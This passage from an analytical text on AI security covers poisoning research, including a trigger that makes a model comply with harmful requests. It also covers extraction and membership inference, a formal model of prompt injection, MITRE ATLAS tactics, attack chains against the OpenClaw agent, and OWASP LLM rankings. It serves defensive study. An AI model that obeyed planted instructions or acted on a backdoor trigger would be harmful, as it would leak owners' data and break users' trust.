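Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and trained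 three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, so each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

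The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

A defender who assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data would have greatly overestimated the number of documents needed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the study. A more careful defender might have tested the smallest model, found that 250 documents were enough, and scaled the number up in proportion to the data. That gives about 5,400 documents for the largest model, still more than 20 times too many. The difference matters because each document adds to the attacker's work, and one person could write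 250 documents while few could plant 155,000 in the sources that a developer collects.

Souly and colleagues checked the result in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters, the attack needed more examples in total. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

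Anthropic's summary restricts the pre-training finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The experiment with harmful requests involved more serious behaviour, but it poisoned fine-tuning data, which may be harder for an attacker to reach than the public web. When the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 further steps, the language-switch backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and declined to generalise from them.

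The study also did not include models above 13 billion parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, and 250 documents would be about four parts in a hundred million of that. The trend gives some reason to think that a few hundred documents might still be enough, but this is an extrapolation. The study does establish that a defence designed for attackers who control a fixed percentage of the data is based on a bad model of the attacker, at least for backdoors of this kind.

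### Extraction and membership inference

An attacker who wants information may leave the training data and the model alone and only send queries. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy g that disagrees with the target f as rarely as possible:

minimise Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], using at most B queries to f

The probability is over the inputs x that the attacker cares about. For example, an attacker who wants to copy a fraud model cares about realistic claims, not random numbers.

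The insurer's score shows why the budget B has to specify what each answer contains. The score has four unknown numbers (three weights and an offset). If the service returns the score itself, four suitable queries give four equations, and the attacker can solve them exactly. If it returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", each answer carries much less information and the attacker needs many more queries.

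Such answers also can't reveal the exact weights, however many the attacker collects. Doubling the weights and the offset gives a model with weights (4, −2, 1) and offset −1, which flags the same claims as the original. An attacker who sees only the flags can't tell the two models apart, but doesn't need to, because either works perfectly as a copy. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine learning models in general, citing research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable in the worst case. However, the formula above requires only a low rate of disagreement, which is easier to achieve than agreement on every input. A copy that matches the original on 98% of inputs may be good enough to sell or to use in planning an evasion attack.

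Membership inference takes the form of a game. A fair coin decides whether a particular record goes into the training data. The developer trains the model, and the attacker, who knows the record and can query the model, guesses which way the coin fell. The score is

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is how often the attacker says "member" when the record was in the data, and the false-positive rate is how often the attacker says it when the record was not. Somebody who always says "member" has a rate of 1 for both and an advantage of 0. A perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. The game can be won because training lowers the loss on the records in the training data, so the model tends to fit those records better than new ones.

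The advantage is a convenient number, but very different attackers can have the same advantage. Suppose that 100 people out of 10,000 were in a medical data set. One attacker has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 70%, and so names 80 of the people in the data set along with 6,930 who were not. Another has rates of 10% and 0%, and names ten people in the data set and nobody else. Both have an advantage of 0.1, but the first attacker's list is nearly useless, while the second has exposed ten people with certainty. It is therefore better to report both the advantage and the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

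Membership inference is unusual among these attacks in having a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy is a method of adding randomness to a computation so that no single record can affect the result much. A parameter ε, unrelated to the ε of the fraud example, sets how much is too much. In the original form of the definition, it follows that no attacker can have an advantage above

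(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.05, and with ε = 1 it is about 0.46. Small values reduce accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. For that value, the formula gives a limit so close to 1 that it excludes almost nothing. The real protection is probably better, since the analysis assumes the worst case at every step, and they recommend measuring it by attacking the system. Differential privacy does not protect against model extraction, because it protects the records and not the model.

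### Prompt injection

For prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the text that a language model reads and chooses it to make an unwanted action more likely:

maximise the average over u of Pr[M(s, u, c) is in W], over all c in C

M is the model, s the developer's system prompt, u the user's request, c the attacker's text, and W the set of unwanted actions, such as sending a private file to an outsider. The average is over likely user requests, since the attacker usually doesn't know which one a user will make. This is the indirect form; in the direct form, the attacker chooses u. The earlier formula for a supplier's file with a false account number adds a search step to the indirect form.

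The formula resembles the one for evasion, but three parts are harder to specify, the first being C. An altered image should look like the original, but an injected paragraph has no original to resemble. C might contain any text up to a certain length, or only text that a filter would accept or a human reader would not find strange, and the results will differ greatly depending on this choice.

W is harder still. For an agent, a tester can often define W by what appears in a log, such as a payment to an account not on a list. For a chatbot meant to refuse harmful requests, somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Researchers often use a stand-in that a program can check, such as whether the reply opens with words of agreement. A reply can open that way and still contain nothing useful to the attacker, so the success rate for the stand-in may differ considerably from the rate for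 W.

The third is the number of attempts. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an attack may fail once and work the next time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who tried each attack once would record a success rate near 1%, which is accurate for a single attempt but much lower than the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

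### Worst cases and real attackers

All these formulas assume an attacker who looks for the best possible choice. Apruzzese and colleagues disputed this assumption in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many published attacks depend on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each feature moved slightly.

Their evidence includes a case study, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The detector sends pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to escape detection by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image. None of the alterations appeared to come from optimisation. Other incidents follow the same pattern. ID.me, which checks identities by face recognition, counted more than 80,000 attempts to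 fool its checks in the second half of 2020 by people who wore masks, held up pictures of somebody else or used deepfakes. One man later passed the checks with the help of wigs.

The phishing sample probably over-represents crude attacks, though. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so a page that an expert had optimised to look harmless might never have reached the analysts.

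In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) also argue that the tools researchers use to evaluate attacks measure how well an attack works in isolation, and overlook where the system runs and whether a given attacker could carry the attack out. In their method, the system's owner answers questions about one specific attacker, such as how easily that person could alter the model's inputs. The method combines the answers with success rates from published experiments to rank the threats. They report strong agreement with experts' judgement across six applications. This addresses part of the objection, because an attack that needs access nobody has will rank lower. But the success rates still describe what researchers do once they have access, which may not be what criminals do.

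The main argument for worst-case analysis is that defenders don't know who will attack them next. If no change in Δ alters a decision, then no attacker who stays within Δ can alter it, however they choose the change. A defence tested only against past attackers offers no such assurance. In the fraud example, a limit of 0.1 on every feature means that the score can't fall below 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, whether or not the fraudster uses gradients.

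The argument is sound, but it helps the defender only if Δ contains the changes attackers actually make. Cropping or masking an image changes some pixels completely, so it falls outside the small-change sets that most evasion research uses. A detector proven robust to every invisible change could still miss a cropped page. The critics are therefore right about many of the budgets in the literature, but that isn't a reason to stop looking for the worst case.

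A guarantee also requires a proof, and proofs are rare. The fraud score is simple enough to work out by hand. For neural networks, randomised smoothing can certify some predictions against changes of limited size, though this usually reduces accuracy. Formal verification takes too much computation for large networks. In most other cases the defender has only a list of attacks that failed, which does not rule out a better one.

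The usual remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which the testers know how the defence works and design an attack against it. This matches the order of events in practice, where the defender commits to a defence first and the attacker then looks for a way round it. Testing a new defence only with older attacks reverses that order and makes the defence look stronger than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe two adaptive evaluations. One bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and the other defeated 13 published defences. They find that new defences often look very strong at first but soon fail against an attack that the designers did not foresee. The pattern is much the same for language models. Developers have proposed many defences against direct prompt injection, but models were still highly vulnerable to it when the taxonomy appeared in 2025.

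The two sides' approaches can be combined. A team protecting a phishing detector could use records of real attacks to decide which changes to include in Δ, such as cropping, masking and blurring, and then use optimisation to search for the most damaging versions of them instead of testing a handful of examples.

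## Attacks stated as sequences of adversary actions

The formula for an evasion attack applies to an attacker who can already send inputs to the model. Reaching that point may take several steps, such as finding out which model a company uses, opening an account and building a copy of the model to practise on. ATLAS covers these steps as well as the attack itself.

### Tactics and techniques

ATLAS has five kinds of entry: tactics (the attacker's immediate goals), techniques (the methods), sub-techniques (narrower versions of techniques), mitigations and case studies. A mitigation is a defence, which MITRE links to the techniques it may hinder. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and matches the steps to techniques.

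The attack using the supplier's file with the false account number can be described as a sequence of tactics. The attacker learns which files feed the assistant (Reconnaissance), writes a suitable one (Resource Development) and uploads it (Initial Access). The file stays in the store (Persistence) until the assistant retrieves it to answer a question and the model acts on it (Execution). The company then pays the wrong account (Impact). The technique for the upload is probably MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, which covers any such application that accepts text, including email, shared documents and ticketing systems. The techniques for the next two steps are RAG Poisoning and the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection.

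MITRE (2026) publishes the catalogue as a data file. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. The last column gives the number of techniques under each tactic, excluding sub-techniques.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | ATT&CK counterpart | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | TA0043 | 8 |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | TA0042 | 10 |
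| Initial Access | Get into the system | TA0001 | 7 |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model | None | 4 |
| Execution | Run malicious code | TA0002 | 6 |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | TA0003 | 9 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | TA0004 | 4 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | TA0005 | 15 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 | 7 |
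| Discovery | Learn about the environment from inside | TA0007 | 9 |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | TA0008 | 3 |
| Collection | Gather data and AI artifacts | TA0009 | 4 |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model | None | 6 |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | TA0011 | 4 |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | TA0010 | 6 |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | TA0040 | 9 |

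The last column adds up to 111, although the file has only 101 techniques, because eight of them are listed under more than one tactic. Evasion, for example, is under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact, because an altered input might get an impostor past a face check, hide malware from a detector, or cause harm simply by producing a wrong answer. The mathematical objective may be the same in all three cases, but the defender has to watch a different part of the system in each.

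The tactics roughly follow the order of an intrusion, but real attackers skip stages or return to them. AI Attack Staging comes thirteenth, yet an attacker who trains a substitute model offline may do so before touching the victim's network. MITRE notes that such work is difficult to mitigate because the defender cannot observe it.

MITRE briefly explains each link between a mitigation and a technique. It links segmenting an agent's components, which keeps a compromised part from reaching the others, to seven techniques and sub-techniques, and controlled attacks on one's own system to 33. The links don't include a measure of how well a defence works, and some of the explanations are optimistic. In one entry, MITRE claims that validation "can prevent" prompt injections, although the defences that Vassilev and colleagues reviewed had not prevented them. Readers can more safely treat the mitigations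 as a list of things to try and then test.

### A technique record

The record for Acquire Public AI Artifacts shows what MITRE stores about a technique:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| id | AML.T0002 |
| name | Acquire Public AI Artifacts |
| description | Adversaries may search public sources for the models, data and software that a victim uses, which can help them build a substitute model or craft inputs |
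| references | None |
| created-date | 13 May 2021 |
| modified-date | 27 May 2026 |
| platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| maturity | Realized |
| uuid | A long identifier for software |
| object-type | technique |

MITRE stores the tactic separately from the technique's record, in a list of relationships. In that list, AML.T0002 "achieves" Resource Development, and three sub-techniques "specialize" AML.T0002. One technique can therefore serve several tactics without a duplicate record. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX and Navigator formats, which security software can read.

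The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique concerns. Its fourth value, Enterprise, appears on Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), in which the attacker reads a company's papers and blogs to learn how it uses AI. This action targets the organisation and does not depend on the type of model. Unlike the record for AML.T0002, this record also has a field for the corresponding ATT&CK technique, T1596.

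MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three values by the evidence for a technique:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective on a realistic AI-enabled system, in a demonstration or in a red team exercise, where testers play the attacker.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

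A technique and its sub-techniques can have different values. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. Search Open Technical Databases is Demonstrated, but two of its three sub-techniques are only Feasible. A team that filters by the parent technique's value may therefore overestimate the evidence for a particular sub-technique.

### Growth since 2021

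| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 178 |

The June 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), whose notes also record 13 case studies. The catalogue gained 65 entries in its first four years and another 66 in the next ten months. The July figures matched those in *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security vendor Expel, as updated on 12 August 2026. The tactics have hardly changed, and the difference between 15 and 16 is due to Lateral Movement, which MITRE created in October 2025.

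Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns agents. MITRE developed the first agent techniques with the security firm Zenity and released them in September 2025, adding seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor guide, refers to 14 new techniques, a figure that must include sub-techniques. Such mixed counts are common and make the catalogue's growth look faster or slower than it is.

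Several of the new entries describe attacks that turn an agent's ordinary functions against its owner. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory or in a long-running conversation, where they can affect later tasks. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker gets the agent to send data out. Zenity lists sending emails, changing documents and updating customer records as variants of tool misuse. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name fits these attacks better because the tool may be working as its maker intended.

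Other entries depend on one another. MITRE's *Triggered* defines a form of prompt injection that takes effect when a user acts or an event occurs. The attacker may first use a Discovery technique to learn which events activate the agent, and may already have planted the text through a public-facing application. A defender who looked only at the moment of injection would miss both earlier chances to detect the attack.

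In early 2026 MITRE added a technique called AI Service API, which Zenity helped to shape. In this technique, attackers use an AI provider's interface as part of a longer intrusion and rely on existing infrastructure to stay hidden. MITRE places it under Command and Control, and the AI service may be a channel between the attacker and a compromised computer rather than the target.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE had moved to monthly releases by May. They credit the Secure AI project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. The project also wrote test scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots, so that defenders can rehearse an attack. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, reports 57 case studies in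 the May release, up from 33 in September 2025.

The rise in agent techniques probably reflects both new attacks and new attention, and the two cannot be separated using the catalogue, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how fast attacks are increasing. Sixteen organisations contributed to Secure AI, including five banks, Microsoft and several security companies, and Zenity sells protection for agents. Contributors with an interest in a type of attack will find and report more of it.

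### ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and intends the two to complement each other. An attacker may steal an employee's password and move through a company's network, as in any other intrusion, before interacting with a model. This is why 14 of the tactics in ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK.

AI Model Access has no counterpart among the tactics used to describe ordinary intrusions. Its four techniques range from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where a system collects its data. Access in an ordinary intrusion is usually unauthorised, but a customer who pays to query a model already has a useful level of access, which is also why evasion fits STRIDE badly. AI Attack Staging, the other tactic without a counterpart, covers work such as training a substitute model, poisoning the target and crafting inputs for it.

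These two tactics contain only ten of the 101 techniques, so they understate how much of ATLAS is specific to AI. Prompt injection, for instance, is under Execution, which MITRE describes as running malicious code, although the injected text is ordinary language. The shared tactics also diverge over time. ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, but the July ATLAS file still has the single tactic.

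The boundary became less clear on 13 October 2026, when MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK. The release added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the part on company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The claim that these include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents rests on a Japanese trade report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

If the trade report is right, an incident responder will be able to record a hijacked agent using ATT&CK alone. Both catalogues would then cover AI attacks, but in different depth. ATT&CK would have the few that someone investigating a company network is most likely to meet, and ATLAS would have the detail, including three forms of prompt injection and the steps for learning how an agent is set up. The overlap is probably small so far. The company-network part of ATT&CK grew from 222 techniques in April to 227 in October,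 and at least one of the reported additions, the theft of app-specific passwords, has nothing to do with attacking a model. But the same action may now have an identifier in each catalogue, so a team that counts incidents by identifier could count one attack twice.

In "AI-enabled" techniques, the attacker uses AI and the victim may have none. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK to classify a year of Anthropic's investigations into hackers who misused AI. ATT&CK seems the right choice, since a phishing email does the same thing to its victim whether a person or an AI wrote it. ATLAS includes deepfakes, which may deceive a person just as well as a model, so it isn't strictly limited to attacks on AI either.

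### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. According to Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, the team matched the behaviour in the incidents to ATLAS entries and diagrammed the steps of the attacks in order. They used the diagram to find chokepoints, which are techniques that adversaries rely on.

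Three simplified attacks on an agent of this kind show how the method works:

1. An owner has left the agent's control page open to the internet. The attacker finds it by scanning (Reconnaissance), gets in (Initial Access), learns which tools the agent has (Discovery), makes the agent use them (Execution) and receives private files (Exfiltration).
2. The attacker publishes a useful-looking tool that contains hidden instructions (Resource Development). An owner installs it (Initial Access). The agent follows the instructions and calls its other tools (Execution), which send files out (Exfiltration).
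3. The attacker sends the owner an email with hidden instructions (Initial Access). The agent reads it, follows the instructions and calls its tools (Execution), with the same result (Exfiltration).

The open control page has a real parallel. An unofficial summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists a case study named Exposed OpenClaw Control Interfaces.

Combining the three chains gives a simple attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attack needs and how they depend on one another. Scanning is on one path, prompt injection is on two, and AI Agent Tool Invocation is on all three. A perfect defence against prompt injection would still leave the control page open, but restricting what the tools may do would affect every attack. An analyst who examined the incidents separately might well have recommended three unrelated repairs.

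However, a step that looks like a chokepoint may not be one if the graph omits a path. Suppose the attacker who enters through the control page also finds stored passwords there. The attacker can then log in to the owner's email from another computer without using the agent's tools. Once this path is added to the graph, tool invocation is no longer on every path. Incident reports may not reveal such alternatives, because they show the route the attacker took, and attackers have no reason to try another until somebody blocks the first.

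How often a technique appears also depends on how broadly it is defined. AI Agent Tool Invocation covers nearly everything an agent does to the outside world, so few attacks on agents are likely to avoid it. If MITRE had divided it into sending messages, changing files and spending money, each part would appear on fewer paths. A narrow technique that recurs across many incidents is therefore more informative than a broad one. The word "likeliest" in Sundar's title also calls for some caution, because how often a technique appears in incidents involving one product is weak evidence about other products.

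Even a real chokepoint may be hard to close. Removing an agent's tools, for example, prevents tool misuse but also stops the agent from doing its job. The practical options are to limit each tool's permissions, isolate the components so that one cannot reach the rest, or require a person's approval for serious actions. Approval takes little effort for a payment that happens once a week, but it is nearly useless for an action that happens every minute, because people stop reading the requests.

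### A study of 93 attacks

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns across the whole field, whereas Sundar's team studied incidents around one agent. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm from AI) and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract tactics, techniques, weaknesses and stages of development from more than 300 articles, and examined 854 machine learning software repositories for known flaws.

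The methods that dominated were largely products of research:

- gradient-based attacks;
- automated jailbreaking, in which software searches for prompts that get a model to break its own rules;
- poisoning of federated learning, where several parties train a model together;
- backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images;
- attacks that ask a model to compare candidate inputs and use its preferences to improve the next attempt.

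The effects were mainly on pre-training and models in use. The study also reports some threats as missing from ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. ATLAS has an entry for extraction through queries, at least in the July 2026 file, so the finding seems to be more about particular attacks than a missing type of attack.

The choice of sources accounts for much of this ranking. Papers supplied 59% of the threats, ATLAS 28% and the incident database 13%. Researchers publish attacks that are new and technically interesting, not simple crimes such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. The prominence of gradient-based attacks is therefore weak evidence about what attackers do, and it doesn't refute the finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that the phishing pages they examined showed no sign of optimisation. A sample drawn mostly from incidents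 might have produced a very different ranking.

The ATLAS portion is also mixed. Foundjem and colleagues call all 26 entries real-world incidents, but ATLAS case studies include demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack can work but not that anyone has suffered one. The labels also need checking, because the study names GPT-2, a language model, among its examples of convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition. That may be a slip in the writing, but automatic extraction can introduce this kind of error, and a later count would preserve it.

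The most common flaws in the repositories were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. All three are old problems in ordinary software. Vulnerabilities were most prominent in repositories including TensorFlow, OpenCV, Notebook and NumPy, which many machine learning projects use. Popular software attracts more scrutiny, so this doesn't show that these projects are less secure than the alternatives. The results suggest that a team using ATLAS alone would miss many of the problems that ATT&CK and ordinary patching address.

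### Evidence and priorities

Critics complain that ATLAS lists techniques without ranking them, and that it is always behind because it follows documented attacks. Cisco's framework report makes the second complaint. The maturity field partly addresses this delay, since a technique that has worked only in a laboratory can enter the catalogue as Feasible, and monthly releases shorten it further. But ATLAS still can't include an attack that a designer foresees from a diagram until somebody has shown that it works.

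Maturity is a less satisfactory answer to the complaint about ranking. Cunningham and Dotter present the new filter on the ATLAS website as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats, and it helps with this to a limited extent. A company that runs only a fraud classifier can set aside the techniques that apply solely to generative or agentic systems, then look first at those that criminals have used. A vendor's claim that an attack is widespread is open to question if MITRE lists the attack as Feasible.

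The definitions, however, concern the best available evidence for an attack and leave out how often it happens, so a single incident is enough for a rating of Realized. The ratings also do not measure difficulty. MITRE rates the use of journals and conference proceedings to study a victim as Feasible, although almost anyone can do it. The rating is presumably low because nobody has documented an attacker doing so. Reading a paper leaves little trace, and attacks that are hard to detect will tend to look less mature than they are.

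Counting techniques is no substitute for a ranking either. Guru and colleagues found patterns that challenge the assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more technically sophisticated or use more techniques. Counting can also mislead defenders who use techniques as a checklist. The MITRE centre where Sundar works describes a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques could hide gaps in how well the defences worked.

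A team therefore has to add information about its own system. Suppose one technique is Realized but needs access that only two trusted employees have. The team puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% a year and the cost at £2 million, an expected loss of £2,000 a year. Another technique is only Feasible, but any customer could try it. The team puts the chance at 5% a year and the cost at £100,000, an expected loss of £5,000 a year. The second technique ranks higher by expected loss, although it ranks lower by maturity. The 5% is a guess, and if the true figure were below 2%, the first technique would rank higher on both measures. Evidence from incidents can narrow such guesses for Realized techniques, but for Feasible ones the team may have little evidence beyond published experiments and its own tests.

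## Attacks stated as application failures

An OWASP entry starts from the failure rather than the attacker, so a developer can look for the fault without first working out who might exploit it. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications in the first 48 hours.

### What an entry contains

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that each entry in the list describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The entry on excessive agency, as summarised by Respan, a company that sells security tests for agents, attributes the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an extension that only needs to read a mailbox might also be able to send mail, a tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can delete records, or an important action might go ahead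 without anybody confirming it. The recommended mitigations are to remove unnecessary tools, narrow the permissions, and have ordinary code check each privileged action just before it runs.

Excessive agency is a fault that exists as soon as somebody gives an application too much power. An ambiguous request from an honest user may then be enough to cause harm. Excessive agency is not a technique in ATLAS's sense, because it isn't something an attacker does. It isn't a formal objective either, because the entry specifies no quantity to maximise and no limits on the attacker. A team can find the fault by reading a configuration file, but it would have to choose an attack and a budget before it could measure a success rate.

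The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on 3 August 2026. The last column of the table below roughly classifies what each entry's name refers to.

| Rank | Entry | What goes wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input from any source changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out, through an answer, a log or a tool call | Consequence |
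| 3 | Excessive agency | The application lets a confused or manipulated model do damage | Design fault |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, data set or platform from outside is compromised, or is not what its supplier claimed | Origin of the problem |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model, at any stage from pre-training to retrieval | Attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users can trigger computation without limit, causing outages, large bills or theft of the model by copying | Design fault |
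| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program trusts output that is wrong or unsupported | Consequence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract or infer the system prompt, tool descriptions or other concealed instructions | Consequence |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The similarity search behind a retrieval store returns planted passages or another customer's documents | Design fault |
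| 10 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser, database or command line without checking it | Design fault |

One incident can fit several rows because the names refer to different kinds of things. For example, an email with hidden instructions might make an assistant forward a confidential contract to a stranger. The attack is prompt injection, the design fault is excessive agency, and the consequence is sensitive information disclosure. All three labels are correct, and each suggests a different repair.

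OWASP distinguishes between some of its entries. For instance, improper output handling covers unsafe use of output, while misinformation covers output that is wrong. Respan also separates vector weaknesses from prompt injection, because many attacks on the search succeed with text that contains no instructions. This distinction helps classify the attack that used a supplier's file with a false account number. If the file contains an instruction to ignore other sources, the attack is prompt injection. If it only states the number in words that match employees' likely questions, the vector entry fits better. The assistant's answer is misinformation in both cases.

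Some attacks that are separate in NIST's taxonomy share an entry here. Model extraction comes under unbounded consumption because the attacker needs many queries, and a limit on use would hinder both copying the model and overspending. But limiting the number of requests may not be enough to control spending. If a request normally costs £0.01, a limit of 100 an hour allows £1 of spending an hour, but an attacker who can write requests that cost £3 each could run up £300 within the same limit. Respan therefore recommends a spending limit as well.

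### Votes and incidents

Practitioners' votes had 75% of the weight in the 2026 ranking and incident data had 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, then built classifiers to read them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were left out.

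The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that one noisy year of data could not overturn practitioners' judgement. That is reasonable, but 25% is still a choice, and first place may depend on it. Suppose the vote and the data each give every entry a score from 0 to 1, and the final score is

S = (1 − w)V + wI

where V is the score from the vote, I the score from the incidents and w the weight on incidents. Say that prompt injection has V = 1 and I = 0.05, while information disclosure has V = 0.7 and I = 0.8. With w = 0.25, prompt injection wins by 0.7625 to 0.725. With w = 0.3, it loses by 0.715 to 0.73. The scores are invented, but the real ones must have a similar pattern if OWASP used a formula of this kind, because prompt injection came first overall despite a very low place in the incident data.

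OWASP probably did not average the two rankings. Prompt injection could have ranked no higher than eleventh by incidents, so even if practitioners ranked it first, its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that ranked second or third in both would place above it. Information disclosure seems to have ranked about that high in both, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' views of it closely match the incident data.

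Miessler, who has led OWASP projects, argues that such rankings are not science because the companies that submit data favour the flaws their own business deals with. Public databases avoid that bias but have others. A flaw in a widely used product is much more likely to get into a vulnerability database than one in a company's private assistant. Coverage is also incomplete. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) points out that CVE, the best-known catalogue of software flaws, is not guaranteed to include every public disclosure.

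The votes and the data agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, mainly because practitioners now worry more about cost. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by AI assistants. The drop only means that other entries overtook it, so a team that has found this flaw in its application has no reason to delay fixing it.

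### Why prompt injection has few recorded incidents

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injections and so fewer successful ones reach a public database. On this account, the count understates the risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis, goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

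Other explanations would produce the same count. Victims may not notice injections, or may not report them. Attackers may rarely use the method. The incidents may also be in the data under other labels. For example, a classifier could easily have put the forwarded contract under information disclosure, because a report that a contract leaked has enough detail for that label even if nobody found out that hidden instructions caused the leak.

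| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many attempts, with far more successes where defences are weak | Logs of blocked attempts, and comparisons of similar applications with and without defences |
| Victims do not notice or report | Many successes that are missing from public databases | Forensic checks, insurers' claims, anonymous surveys |
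| Attackers rarely try | Few attempts, even against applications without defences | Undefended decoy applications that record who attacks them |
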